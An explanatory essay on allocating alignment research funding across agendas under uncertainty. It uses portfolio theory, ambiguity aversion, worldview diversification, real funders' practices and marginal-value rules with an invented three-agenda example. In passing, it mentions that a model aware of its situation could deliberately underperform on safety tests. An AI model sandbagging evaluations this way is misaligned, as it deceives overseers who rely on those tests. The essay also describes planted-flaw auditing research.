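# Dividing money among alignment research agendas when nobody knows which will work

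## The decision a funder faces, and the example used throughout

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund it. Researchers pursue many agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own account of how they would help make AI systems safe. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorts the field into about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or just the people who lead it and work with one another.

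No funder can fully fund 70 alignment research agendas, so it has to decide what share of its budget each one receives before knowing which will work. An investor choosing securities has a similar problem, and much of the theory comes from finance. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) divides the investor's task into two stages, forming beliefs about how securities will perform and then choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs. It addresses the second stage and sets the first aside as a difficult question. Most of an alignment funder's difficulties start in the first stage, with forming beliefs about how each agenda will perform.

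One option for a funder is scalable oversight, which means finding ways for a weaker overseer, human or machine, to supervise a more capable AI system, for example by making two such systems debate each other. Another is interpretability, where researchers study how a model represents concepts internally, in the hope of catching something like deception at its source. A third is work on systems that are safe by construction, which aims for quantitative guarantees about what a system will do, like those engineers give for jet engines.

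*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, covers all three and raises a doubt about each. Debate and similar methods might not carry over to superhuman systems. Interpretability may offer little that simpler techniques don't. Nobody can give strong guarantees about frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, with current methods. Published lists of priorities give no method for weighing such doubts against each other. The AI Security Institute, a British government funder, describes the work it wants to support in *Our priority research areas* and warns readers not to take a more detailed entry as a sign of a more important area.

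### Why the payoffs are guesses

Alignment funders have no equivalent of the record a drug company can consult to see how many earlier compounds at the same stage reached the market. They ultimately want an agenda that keeps AI systems safe once those systems are more capable than the people overseeing them, and no agenda has yet had the chance to show that it can. Agendas also don't last long enough to build up a record. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* surveyed the field in 2023, and one of its compilers wrote that in five years "the live agendas have changed completely". The 2025 edition keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but an agenda can end up there because its researchers moved on, which is weak evidence that the idea was wrong.

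Progress is also hard to see along the way. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, compared alignment with areas of machine learning that have a trusted number to improve. People who design model architectures, for example, try to lower perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Alignment researchers have no such score, so it is "hard to tell which research bets (if any) are paying out", including debate and interpretability. As a partial remedy, Marks suggested planting a flaw in a model and measuring how much a given research tool helps an automated auditor find it. Richard Ngo, replying under the post, agreed that the field has no such measure yet, but objected that bad metrics are worse than none and that not knowing which bets are paying out is the correct state for a field this confusing.

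The decision is difficult partly because "works" has no single meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between performing tasks reliably, showing good social judgement and avoiding an AI takeover, and raises the possibility that these goals conflict. For example, a model that better understands its own situation may make fewer mistakes, but may also be better at deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

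*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. Measuring the gap between what a system pursues and what people want would require a formal statement of what people want, and anyone who had that could use it to build a better system. This claim seems too strong for planted flaws, where the experimenter already knows the right answer. But planted flaws are laboratory cases, and an appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* warns of tools that work only on such cases.

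A more practical obstacle is that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Researchers use stand-ins instead, such as honesty evaluations or deliberately flawed models, and then have to judge how much the results mean. The paper classes dividing resources between research directions as another task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

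Another worry is that funders may get only one chance. An investor who misjudges one year can usually try again the next, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, an over-optimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone catches the mistake. In Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, however, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, but he describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. If he is right, researchers can learn from repeated trials on such models, but those trials don't test the alignment of superhuman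 models, which is what the money is for.

Unsurprisingly, opinions about how hard the whole problem is vary widely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

### Risk, correlation and ambiguity

A funder's estimates of each agenda's chance of success are therefore credences, the probabilities a person assigns to claims, and are not calculated from past frequencies. Markowitz expected investors to act on probability beliefs even when those beliefs were partly subjective, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not they are.

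A project might yield one unit of benefit with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around the expected value, as the average squared distance from it. Both possible results are 0.5 away, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.5, and is in the same units as the benefit.

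If a funder backs two such projects, the expected total is 1, however their outcomes are linked. If the projects are independent, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the variance is 0.5. If they always succeed or fail together, the total is 0 or 2 and the variance doubles to 1. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0. Correlation measures this link, and is 0 for the independent pair, 1 for the pair that succeeds or fails together, and -1 for the opposed pair.

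Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is poorly diversified despite its size because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Alignment agendas can be linked in a similar way when they rely on the same assumption. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, observed that some safety researchers assume future AI systems will resemble present ones and others don't. If future systems turn out to be different, the agendas that rely on this assumption are likely to suffer together.

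All of this takes the probabilities as given. Economists call uncertainty about outcomes "risk" when the probabilities are taken as known, and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity". The classic discussion is Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) retells Ellsberg's thought experiment with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions.

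A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on black wins with a probability anywhere between 0 and 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red. Many of the same people also prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to one on "red or yellow", which wins with a probability anywhere between 1/3 and 1. No single probability for black can account for both choices, because the first makes sense only if black's chance is below 1/3 and the second only if it is above 1/3. People who choose this way are avoiding the unknown probability itself. Formenti considers that defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough, though it breaks an axiom of standard decision theory.

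Formenti also distinguishes misspecification, the possibility that the truth lies outside every set of probabilities anyone has considered. This is a real possibility with agendas this young, but it is hard to quantify, and the example below includes no estimate of it.

### The example

All the numbers below are invented, and the letters don't stand for real agendas. The example provides one set of figures for comparing the allocations that different rules produce.

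A funder has $100 million to divide among three agendas, A, B and C. Each dollar spent on an agenda yields one unit of benefit if the agenda works and nothing if it fails. A and B rest on similar assumptions, so their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. C's outcome is independent of both.

| Agenda | Best-guess chance of working | Range of defensible chances | Standard deviation of expert estimates |
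|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each agenda's expected payoff per dollar equals its chance of working, *p*. Because the payoff is either one or zero, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.09 for C. The standard deviations are about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.30.

A correlation of 0.5 between A and B means that the probability of both working is about 0.15. This is the 0.06 chance that both would work if they were independent, plus their covariance of about 0.09, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of A and B. B's chance of working is 0.20 before anyone knows how A turned out, but it rises to about 0.51 if A works and falls to about 0.07 if A fails. The probability that all three agendas fail is about 0.59, so the $100 million will more likely than not achieve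 nothing, however the funder divides it.

The last two columns of the table describe ambiguity. The range covers every chance of success that an informed person could defend. The standard deviation measures how far the experts' estimates of that chance lie from one another. For A it is 0.12, whereas the 0.46 just given is the standard deviation of A's outcome, which will be one or nothing. If the best guess is the average of the experts' estimates, and the funder gives each estimate equal credence, then disagreement about the chance accounts for 0.0144 (0.12 squared) of A's variance of 0.21, and risk accounts for the remaining 0.1956. The total would still be 0.21 if all the experts agreed on 0.30, so a funder who looks only at A's expected value and variance cannot tell whether they agree.

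Unlike the others, C has a best guess near the bottom of its range. This might happen with an untried idea that most experts expect to fail but a few think could do rather well.

The example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the hundredth million dollars given to an agenda does as much good as the first, whereas real agendas presumably have diminishing returns. It also assumes that the benefits of different agendas add up, but in reality one success might make another unnecessary, or might be worth little without the other.

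Maximizing expected value requires only the best-guess chances. A mean-variance rule also requires the correlations and a figure for how much the funder dislikes variance. A robust rule ignores the best guesses and ranks splits by their worst expected result within the ranges. An ambiguity-averse rule uses the best guesses but subtracts something where the experts disagree. A Kelly-type rule, in its simplest form, treats the best guesses as credences about which agenda will win and divides the money in proportion to them. Unless exactly one agenda will win, it also requires a figure for what the funder would have left if every agenda failed.

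## How funders divide the money now, and their case for fixed shares

More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the donation platform Manifund, lists 13 funders with expected giving of about $1.85 billion for 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation is next at $250 million, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $200 million. Many of these figures are best guesses. The total includes some money twice, because funders also give through each other, and it covers policy work as well as research.

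Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Alignment research gets only part of this. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, puts the technical safety team's own grants in 2025 at more than $150 million.

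A few very large grants make up much of the 2026 total. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field two years earlier. Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems even if they are misaligned, gets more than $70 million over two years.

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government, spreads its money much more widely. In February 2026, the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had over £27 million available and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Those grants would average about £450,000 if they used all the money, but a second round was still to come. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, offers up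 to £1 million per project and occasionally more.

None of these funders appears to publish the percentage of its money that goes to interpretability, scalable oversight or any other technical agenda. A few set aside a sum for a single topic. Manifund lists a joint call from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others offering up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact. It also lists a small fund that planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026 for work on corrigibility, or making AI systems that accept correction from people. Outsiders can't tell from these sums what share of a funder's budget each topic gets, or how much goes to other agendas.

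### Budgets set in advance

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to announcing its shares in advance. It budgeted $10–20 million for the main track of its 2026 round and $2–4 million each for a freedom track and a fairness track. The freedom track is for work on stopping AI from concentrating authority, and the fairness track is for work on using AI to help the disempowered. Each track has its own panel of evaluators, six for the main track and three for each of the others. The fund also planned $2–4 million for each of three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

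The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses separate panels because its organisers worry that a consensus process would under-represent values championed mainly by the political left or right, even if everyone would benefit (*Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, 2026). They therefore give each of these values a panel of people who hold it.

The amounts the panels recommended bore little relation to these budgets. The table shows both in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The 2026 recommended amounts come from Manifund and may still change slightly. The "average evaluator" is a simulated panel member whose judgements are the mean of the other members' judgements.

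| Track | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2026 plan | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Average evaluator | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The freedom track would have received about 14 percent of the 2026 money at the midpoints of the planned ranges, but it received 49 percent. The main track's share fell from a planned 71 percent to 21 percent. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, joined the 2026 round as a second funder and supplied $29 million of the total. That helps explain why the round exceeded its budget, but the freedom track had already exceeded its own in 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder. The final amounts come from a procedure that estimates how much good the next dollar would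 do at each applicant, and the advance budgets evidently don't constrain it.

The tracks don't correspond to subjects either. In 2025 the freedom panel recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the panels. The freedom panel gave $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, and the main panel gave it $46,000. In practice, the budgets divide influence among panels of judges, each of which can fund work anywhere in the field.

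The fund does the same with individuals. Around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants outside the main process, according to Manifund.

Lightcone Commons is a newer platform on which several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Its funders can instead join and leave when they like and "commit nothing in advance". Manifund puts the platform's first round at about $45 million.

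### Worldview diversification

*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, is the fullest defence of dividing a philanthropic budget into shares. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour health charities for the global poor, another farm animal welfare, and another reducing the risk of global catastrophes. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

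Comparing charities that help people with charities that help chickens shows why he didn't rank everything on one scale. By the estimates he used, a malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against battery cages could spare 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns then do about 10,000 times as much good as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, and no good if hens don't suffer in a morally relevant way. More data on malaria or cages would not settle how much a hen's year counts.

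Karnofsky began with the case against diversifying. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1 percent chance that it is right gives it the highest expected value, and a funder who cares only about expected value should give it all the money. He wrote that investors have reason to fear losing everything because bankruptcy has special consequences, but a philanthropist who fails to do any good faces nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, meaning it would accept a large chance of achieving nothing in return for a good enough chance of achieving a lot. His reasons for diversifying therefore can't depend on risk aversion.

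Karnofsky rested most of the case on two conditions, the first of which is strong uncertainty. He thought that any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best guide if new facts came in or if he and his colleagues reasoned better about what they already knew. Part of his evidence was that intelligent people who understood the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. He found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, but he judged overall that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value.

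The other condition is diminishing returns. Karnofsky's rough guess was that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk or farm animal welfare would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and spending a tenth of the budget on one achieves 5X if it is the best and X if it is any of the other nine. Spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 10X, since ten times the money does twice the good. An equal split achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. With these numbers, spending everything on the best worldview achieves more only if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others, which fits his warning that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

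He added that errors in the estimates strengthen the case. Suppose one of the ten, unknown to the funder, actually achieves 1,000X with a tenth of the budget, and another achieves nothing. An equal split is certain to include the exceptional one and is worth about 1,011X in expectation. Backing only the apparent best is worth about 208X, because it has a 10 percent chance of being the exceptional one, and even then ten times the money yields only 2,000X. Without diminishing returns, though, concentration would be worth about 1,040X, slightly more than the equal split. So the possibility of errors alone doesn't give a risk-neutral funder enough reason to spread its money.

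For his other main ethical argument, Karnofsky imagined that worldviews belong to people with different values, rather than being competing guesses about one truth. These people must agree on how to use their resources before any of them knows how much each will have. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they might agree that anyone who ends up much richer than the others will put some money into everyone's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. Under the ten-for-two guess, a rich person who keeps only a tenth of the money for a favourite cause still achieves half as much there. The same person would gain far more from the agreement if someone else turned out to be rich.

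He also gave practical reasons. A funder with staff in many fields can expand quickly in one of them if its opinions change. Economists call the value of keeping such choices open "option value". The funder can also advise donors who hold different views. Lower variance will also bring its results over the years closer to what it expected, which he valued because it helps the funder learn how well it is doing.

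His figures for AI are out of date. In 2016 he thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and that returns would fall steeply much beyond that. Coefficient Giving now commits over $1 billion a year, or tens of millions in an average month, and says it keeps finding opportunities it is excited about. Presumably a field can absorb more money as it grows, so a share based on his 2016 guess would have been badly outdated well before the decade ended.

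### The 2018 plan

Just over a year later, in January 2018, Open Philanthropy described how it expected to turn this into a budget. It would divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. Buckets for the long-term future of civilisation would together get at least 50 percent. About 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity", which at the time meant the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. For practical reasons, policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for at least five years. Open Philanthropy described these numbers as reasonably likely but easy to change, and left the final decision to the donors.

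Much of the plan explains why a single measure of good per dollar would not work. Open Philanthropy's staff saw no principled way to convert the values of one worldview into those of another, and the choice of unit, which ought to be arbitrary, decided the outcome. If they measured value in human lives, a 10 percent probability that a chicken's life is worth at least a hundredth of a human's gave chickens enough expected value to receive a great deal of money. If they measured it in chicken lives, even a small probability that a human life is worth an astronomical number of them was enough to put humans first.

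Another worry was that a funder might miss exceptional opportunities. In the plan's example, a funder thinks that campaigns for hens achieve the equivalent of five improved human life-years per dollar and that the best ordinary health charities achieve one per $500. The funder then gets a chance to improve two million human life-years for $1 million, which is two per dollar. That is a thousand times better than the usual health charity but less than half as good as the hen campaigns, so a funder who judged all grants by one measure would turn it down. Open Philanthropy's staff thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking it, and a funder with a separate bucket for human welfare could do so.

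All of these shares divide money among causes or worldviews. Interpretability and scalable oversight would both normally fall under the long-termist heading, so the 50 percent figure doesn't help a funder choose between them. Under the plan, managers spend each bucket's money wherever it best serves that bucket's goal, which means they compare grants within a bucket by a single standard. A funder who wanted fixed shares for alignment agendas would have to apply the case for fixed shares inside a bucket, which its proponents didn't do. The reasons based on diminishing returns and option value might well still apply there, but those that depend on conflicting values are harder to transfer, because people who disagree about which agenda will work often want the same outcome.

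### Too few people to compare grants

Comparing every possible grant with every other takes a lot of expert time, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, so each would have to grant about $23 million in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specialises in urgent gaps, expects to give away $40 million with about one full-time employee.

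Coefficient Giving has responded by shortening its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Decisions this fast leave little time to ask whether another agenda could use the money better. Fuller comparisons are slow. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with twelve evaluators in 2026, takes six to eight months.

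Fixed shares would save a funder's staff some of the work of comparing projects. If the funder has already decided how much interpretability will receive, staff need only compare interpretability projects with each other, which they can do without predicting how the whole field will turn out. However, neither Karnofsky nor the 2018 plan makes this argument, and the diversification they describe requires staff who know every area the funder supports.

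In many areas, funders also have few projects to compare. Coefficient Giving staff write in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities they would like to see have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. A share reserved for such an area would stay unspent until someone started an organisation to use it. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start such organisations, with funding from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand.

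## Fund whatever gains most from the next dollar

Fixed shares save a funder some comparisons, but they can leave money in one agenda when it would do more good in another. Under the marginal-value rule, the funder instead gives each dollar to the agenda where the expected benefit of the next dollar (its marginal value) is highest. If moving a dollar from agenda B to agenda A would raise the total expected benefit, the current split isn't the best one.

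That argument is hard to reject for a funder who cares only about expected benefit. The rule uses only the best-guess chances, so neither the correlation between A and B nor the experts' disagreement affects the split.

In the example, returns are constant and A has the best chance of working, so A gets all $100 million, for an expected benefit of 30 million units. An equal split would yield an expected 20 million. A risk-neutral funder accepts the 70 percent chance that A fails and the funder achieves nothing.

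More awkwardly, the allocation depends heavily on small differences between guesses. If the best guess for A fell from 0.30 to 0.19, which is well inside its defensible range, the whole $100 million would move to B.

### Diminishing returns spread the money

Few funders expect the hundredth million dollars given to a cause to do as much good as the first. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied the marginal-value rule to global health, assuming that most causes have diminishing returns. Its example is a grantmaker choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Protecting a child from seasonal malaria costs about $5 to $6.50 a year, far less than treating cancer, so the money goes to malaria first. As the cheapest opportunities run out, each additional dollar for malaria saves fewer lives, until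 it saves only as many as a dollar spent on cancer would. A large enough grantmaker would eventually fund both, but would give much more to malaria.

A funder can calculate the split once it has a formula for diminishing returns. Suppose an agenda that works yields a benefit of x^(1−k)/(1−k) when it receives x dollars. The number k sets how fast returns diminish. Doubling the money in an agenda divides its marginal value by 2^k. At k = 0, returns are constant. At k = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of x replaces it.

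If the agenda has a chance *p* of working, its expected benefit is *p* times this amount, and its marginal value is *p*/x^k. The best split makes marginal value the same for every agenda. If that common value is m, then *p*/x^k = m, so x = (*p*/m)^(1/k), and each agenda's share is proportional to *p*^(1/k).

At k = 0.5, shares are proportional to *p*², which is 0.09 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.01 for C. Dividing each by their sum of 0.14 gives shares of 64, 29 and 7 percent. The table shows the split of the $100 million, in millions of dollars, for several values of k. Because of rounding, one row adds up to 101.

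| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 57 | 32 | 12 |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 2 | 42 | 34 | 24 |

The split in every row maximises expected benefit, so the spreading doesn't depend on risk aversion. Economists often use the same formula to describe a person's dislike of risk, but here k describes the research, not the funder's attitude to risk. Diminishing returns also make the split less sensitive to changes in the estimates. If the best guess for A fell to 0.19, A's share would drop from 50 to 39 percent under logarithmic returns, but from 100 percent to zero under constant returns.

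The choice of k therefore matters about as much as the chances. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money accomplishes twice as much corresponds to a k of about 0.7. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used 0.375 to model GiveWell's returns and tends to assume logarithmic returns to grantmaking by default.

The same post links k to how much more a funder could spend by accepting less cost-effective grants, which the funder might be able to estimate. Suppose the amount of money that can be spent at or above a given cost-effectiveness follows a power law, and the funder takes the best opportunities first. Benefit then takes exactly the form above, and halving the minimum cost-effectiveness for grants multiplies the amount the funder can spend by 2^(1/k). So k is 1 if halving the minimum would double that amount, and 0.5 if it would quadruple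 it.

Under the formula, the first dollar given to an agenda has infinite marginal value whenever k is above zero, so every agenda with any chance of working gets some money. With logarithmic returns, a fourth agenda with a one-in-a-thousand chance would get about $166,000. Infinite value for the first dollar is hard to believe, because a real agenda needs at least a salary or two before it produces anything.

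The best split also depends on what other funders have already spent, because returns diminish with the total spent on each agenda. If others had put $60 million into A and nothing into B or C, the logarithmic rule would apply to the combined $160 million. The target for A would be $80 million, so the funder would give about $53 million to B, about $27 million to C, and only $20 million to A, even though A has the best chance of working.

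### A single bar

A funder can follow this rule without solving equations. Coefficient Giving sets a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness it will accept in a grant, and funds grants that clear it. In its illustration, the bar is a year of healthy life for $50. If one area has more grants above the bar than its budget covers and another has too few to use its budget, Coefficient Giving can move money from the second to the first until the last dollar does roughly as much good in each.

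The bar is the common value m in the derivation. It makes grants easier to compare, since staff can judge each one against the bar instead of against every other grant. However, the bar has to be expressed in some unit. Malaria grants can be measured in years of healthy life, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress, so two grantmakers could apply the same bar very differently.

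The same reasoning applies to computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that wants more of it for safety research and can take it from customers or from research on more capable models. Gan compares how much taking from each source reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service that customers lose. Neither source is always better. Each further cut to customers' computing power harms them more than the last, so a company that keeps taking from them eventually does better to take some from capability research.

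Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many of the organization's best grants were far above the funding bar but didn't exist until staff had recruited a founder. Ranking the available applications would never have found them. With budgets growing, Berger wants staff to focus less on trade-offs at the margin, but also credits the marginal approach with keeping funders open to ideas that don't fit their own strategy.

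Increasing returns are a more basic problem. *Returns functions and funding gaps* points out that an organisation expecting a large sum may take on riskier and better projects, whereas one that gets small unexpected amounts will probably spend them on its least valuable activity. Suppose C needed $40 million before it could achieve anything. The $17 million it gets under logarithmic returns would be wasted. The funder would have to compare a plan that gives C at least $40 million with one that gives it nothing and divides the money 60/40 between A and B. A funder who looked only at the next dollar would always leave C out, even if the first plan were better.

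### Why returns to research might be logarithmic

Logarithmic returns mean that each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives one argument for expecting them in research, which starts from not knowing how hard a problem is. It considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

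In the model, solving a problem takes a fixed amount of money, and spending less achieves nothing. Let x and y be the smallest and largest amounts it could plausibly take. Someone who has no idea where the amount lies between x and y might give each tenfold range the same probability. The chance of having solved the problem after spending z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

Suppose solving the problem will cost between $100,000 and $1 billion, a range of four tenfold increases, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 points, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. Before any work begins, the eleventh million dollars has about a 1 percent chance of being what solves the problem, compared with about 0.1 percent for the hundred-and-first million.

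If $10 million has produced no solution, the difficulty must be higher than that, and the chance that the next million succeeds rises to about 2 percent. After $100 million without success, the chance is about 0.4 percent, so returns are still diminishing. But in this model they start to increase once spending passes about 37 percent of y, because the funder is certain that $1 billion is enough and success must come within the shrinking amount that remains. A funder who suspects that the problem has no solution should be less encouraged, since a long run of failures also supports that suspicion.

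Money in this model buys a better chance of a fixed benefit, whereas in the example with A, B and C it buys a larger benefit if an agenda works. The expected benefit can follow the same curve in both cases, and *p* can stand for the chance that the problem is solvable at all. In a reply under the post, its author says the value of working on a problem is then *p* times what it would be if a solution certainly existed.

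Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. He assumed that a field contains many problems, that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, and that harder problems are as valuable on average as easier ones. About as many problems then have a difficulty between 10 and 100 as between 1 and 10. Solving the harder group costs ten times as much and yields about the same total benefit. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys a similar amount of progress.

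Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt checked other orders. Perfectly informed researchers, who always choose the problem with the most benefit for its cost, still get roughly logarithmic returns over a central range. Researchers who know nothing might work on every problem equally. In a simulation with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4 when total spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units. If returns were logarithmic, they would have fallen by a factor of 2. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the logarithmic approximation improves when difficulties span a wider range.

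*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) found support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals and on experience curves, which track how an industry's costs fall as it produces more. It's less clear that alignment meets the conditions for them. The argument fails if benefits are very heavy-tailed, meaning one discovery is worth far more than all the rest, because progress then comes in a jump. For a funder who thinks a single breakthrough would settle most of alignment, the model of one problem with unknown difficulty fits better. In that model, returns are logarithmic only in expectation.

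The approximation is also weakest near the start and end of a field, and alignment is a young field. Some agendas may also have a large known cost, such as training a big model, before the uncertain part of the work can start. These agendas return nothing until the funder has covered that cost.

In a later comment under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt said the logarithmic model seemed right to him for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought opportunities to *fund* research might follow a different pattern, because there could be a great deal of mediocre research to pay for, especially once a funder advertises that it has money. He also noted that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best of those remaining will all be about equally good. Returns would then diminish slowly at first, which favours more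 concentration than 50/33/17.

Cotton-Barratt also conjectured that researchers who know what each solution would be worth, but not how hard it is to find, should work on all the problems at once and give each one resources in proportion to its benefit. He didn't prove this, but it follows from the formula for a single problem if all the problems have the same x and y and the researchers fix their plan in advance. A problem worth V has a marginal value of V/(z ln(y/x)), which is equal across problems only when spending z is proportional to V. If some problems may be unsolvable, spending should be proportional to *p* times V. In the example, all three agendas are worth the same if they work, so their shares should be proportional to *p*. A Kelly-type rule can give the same shares for a quite different reason, because it takes the logarithm of the funder's own resources.

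### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure close to the marginal-value rule, called the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In an earlier round, evaluators set each curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those two points. The funder draws similar curves showing how much it values letting each evaluator direct more money.

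A simulation then allocates the budget. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn the algorithm gives money to the applicant that evaluator's curves rank highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the earlier round, it gave out $1,000 at a time. Each payment moves the applicant further along every evaluator's curve, so an evaluator whose favourite already has enough money from others will support another applicant. The evaluators meet to discuss the results, vote on which disagreements to cover, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

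An applicant needs only one enthusiast to get funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says this is deliberate and that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion.

The effect can be large. Suppose four evaluators direct $25 million each, returns are logarithmic, and all four accept the best guesses for A and B. Three of them think C has no chance, and the fourth puts its chance at 0.40. They disagree more sharply than the example assumes, but their average is still 0.10. The first three together give $45 million to A and $30 million to B, and the fourth gives all $25 million to C. A funder who averaged the four opinions and then applied the marginal-value rule would give C $17 million, and a majority vote would give it nothing.

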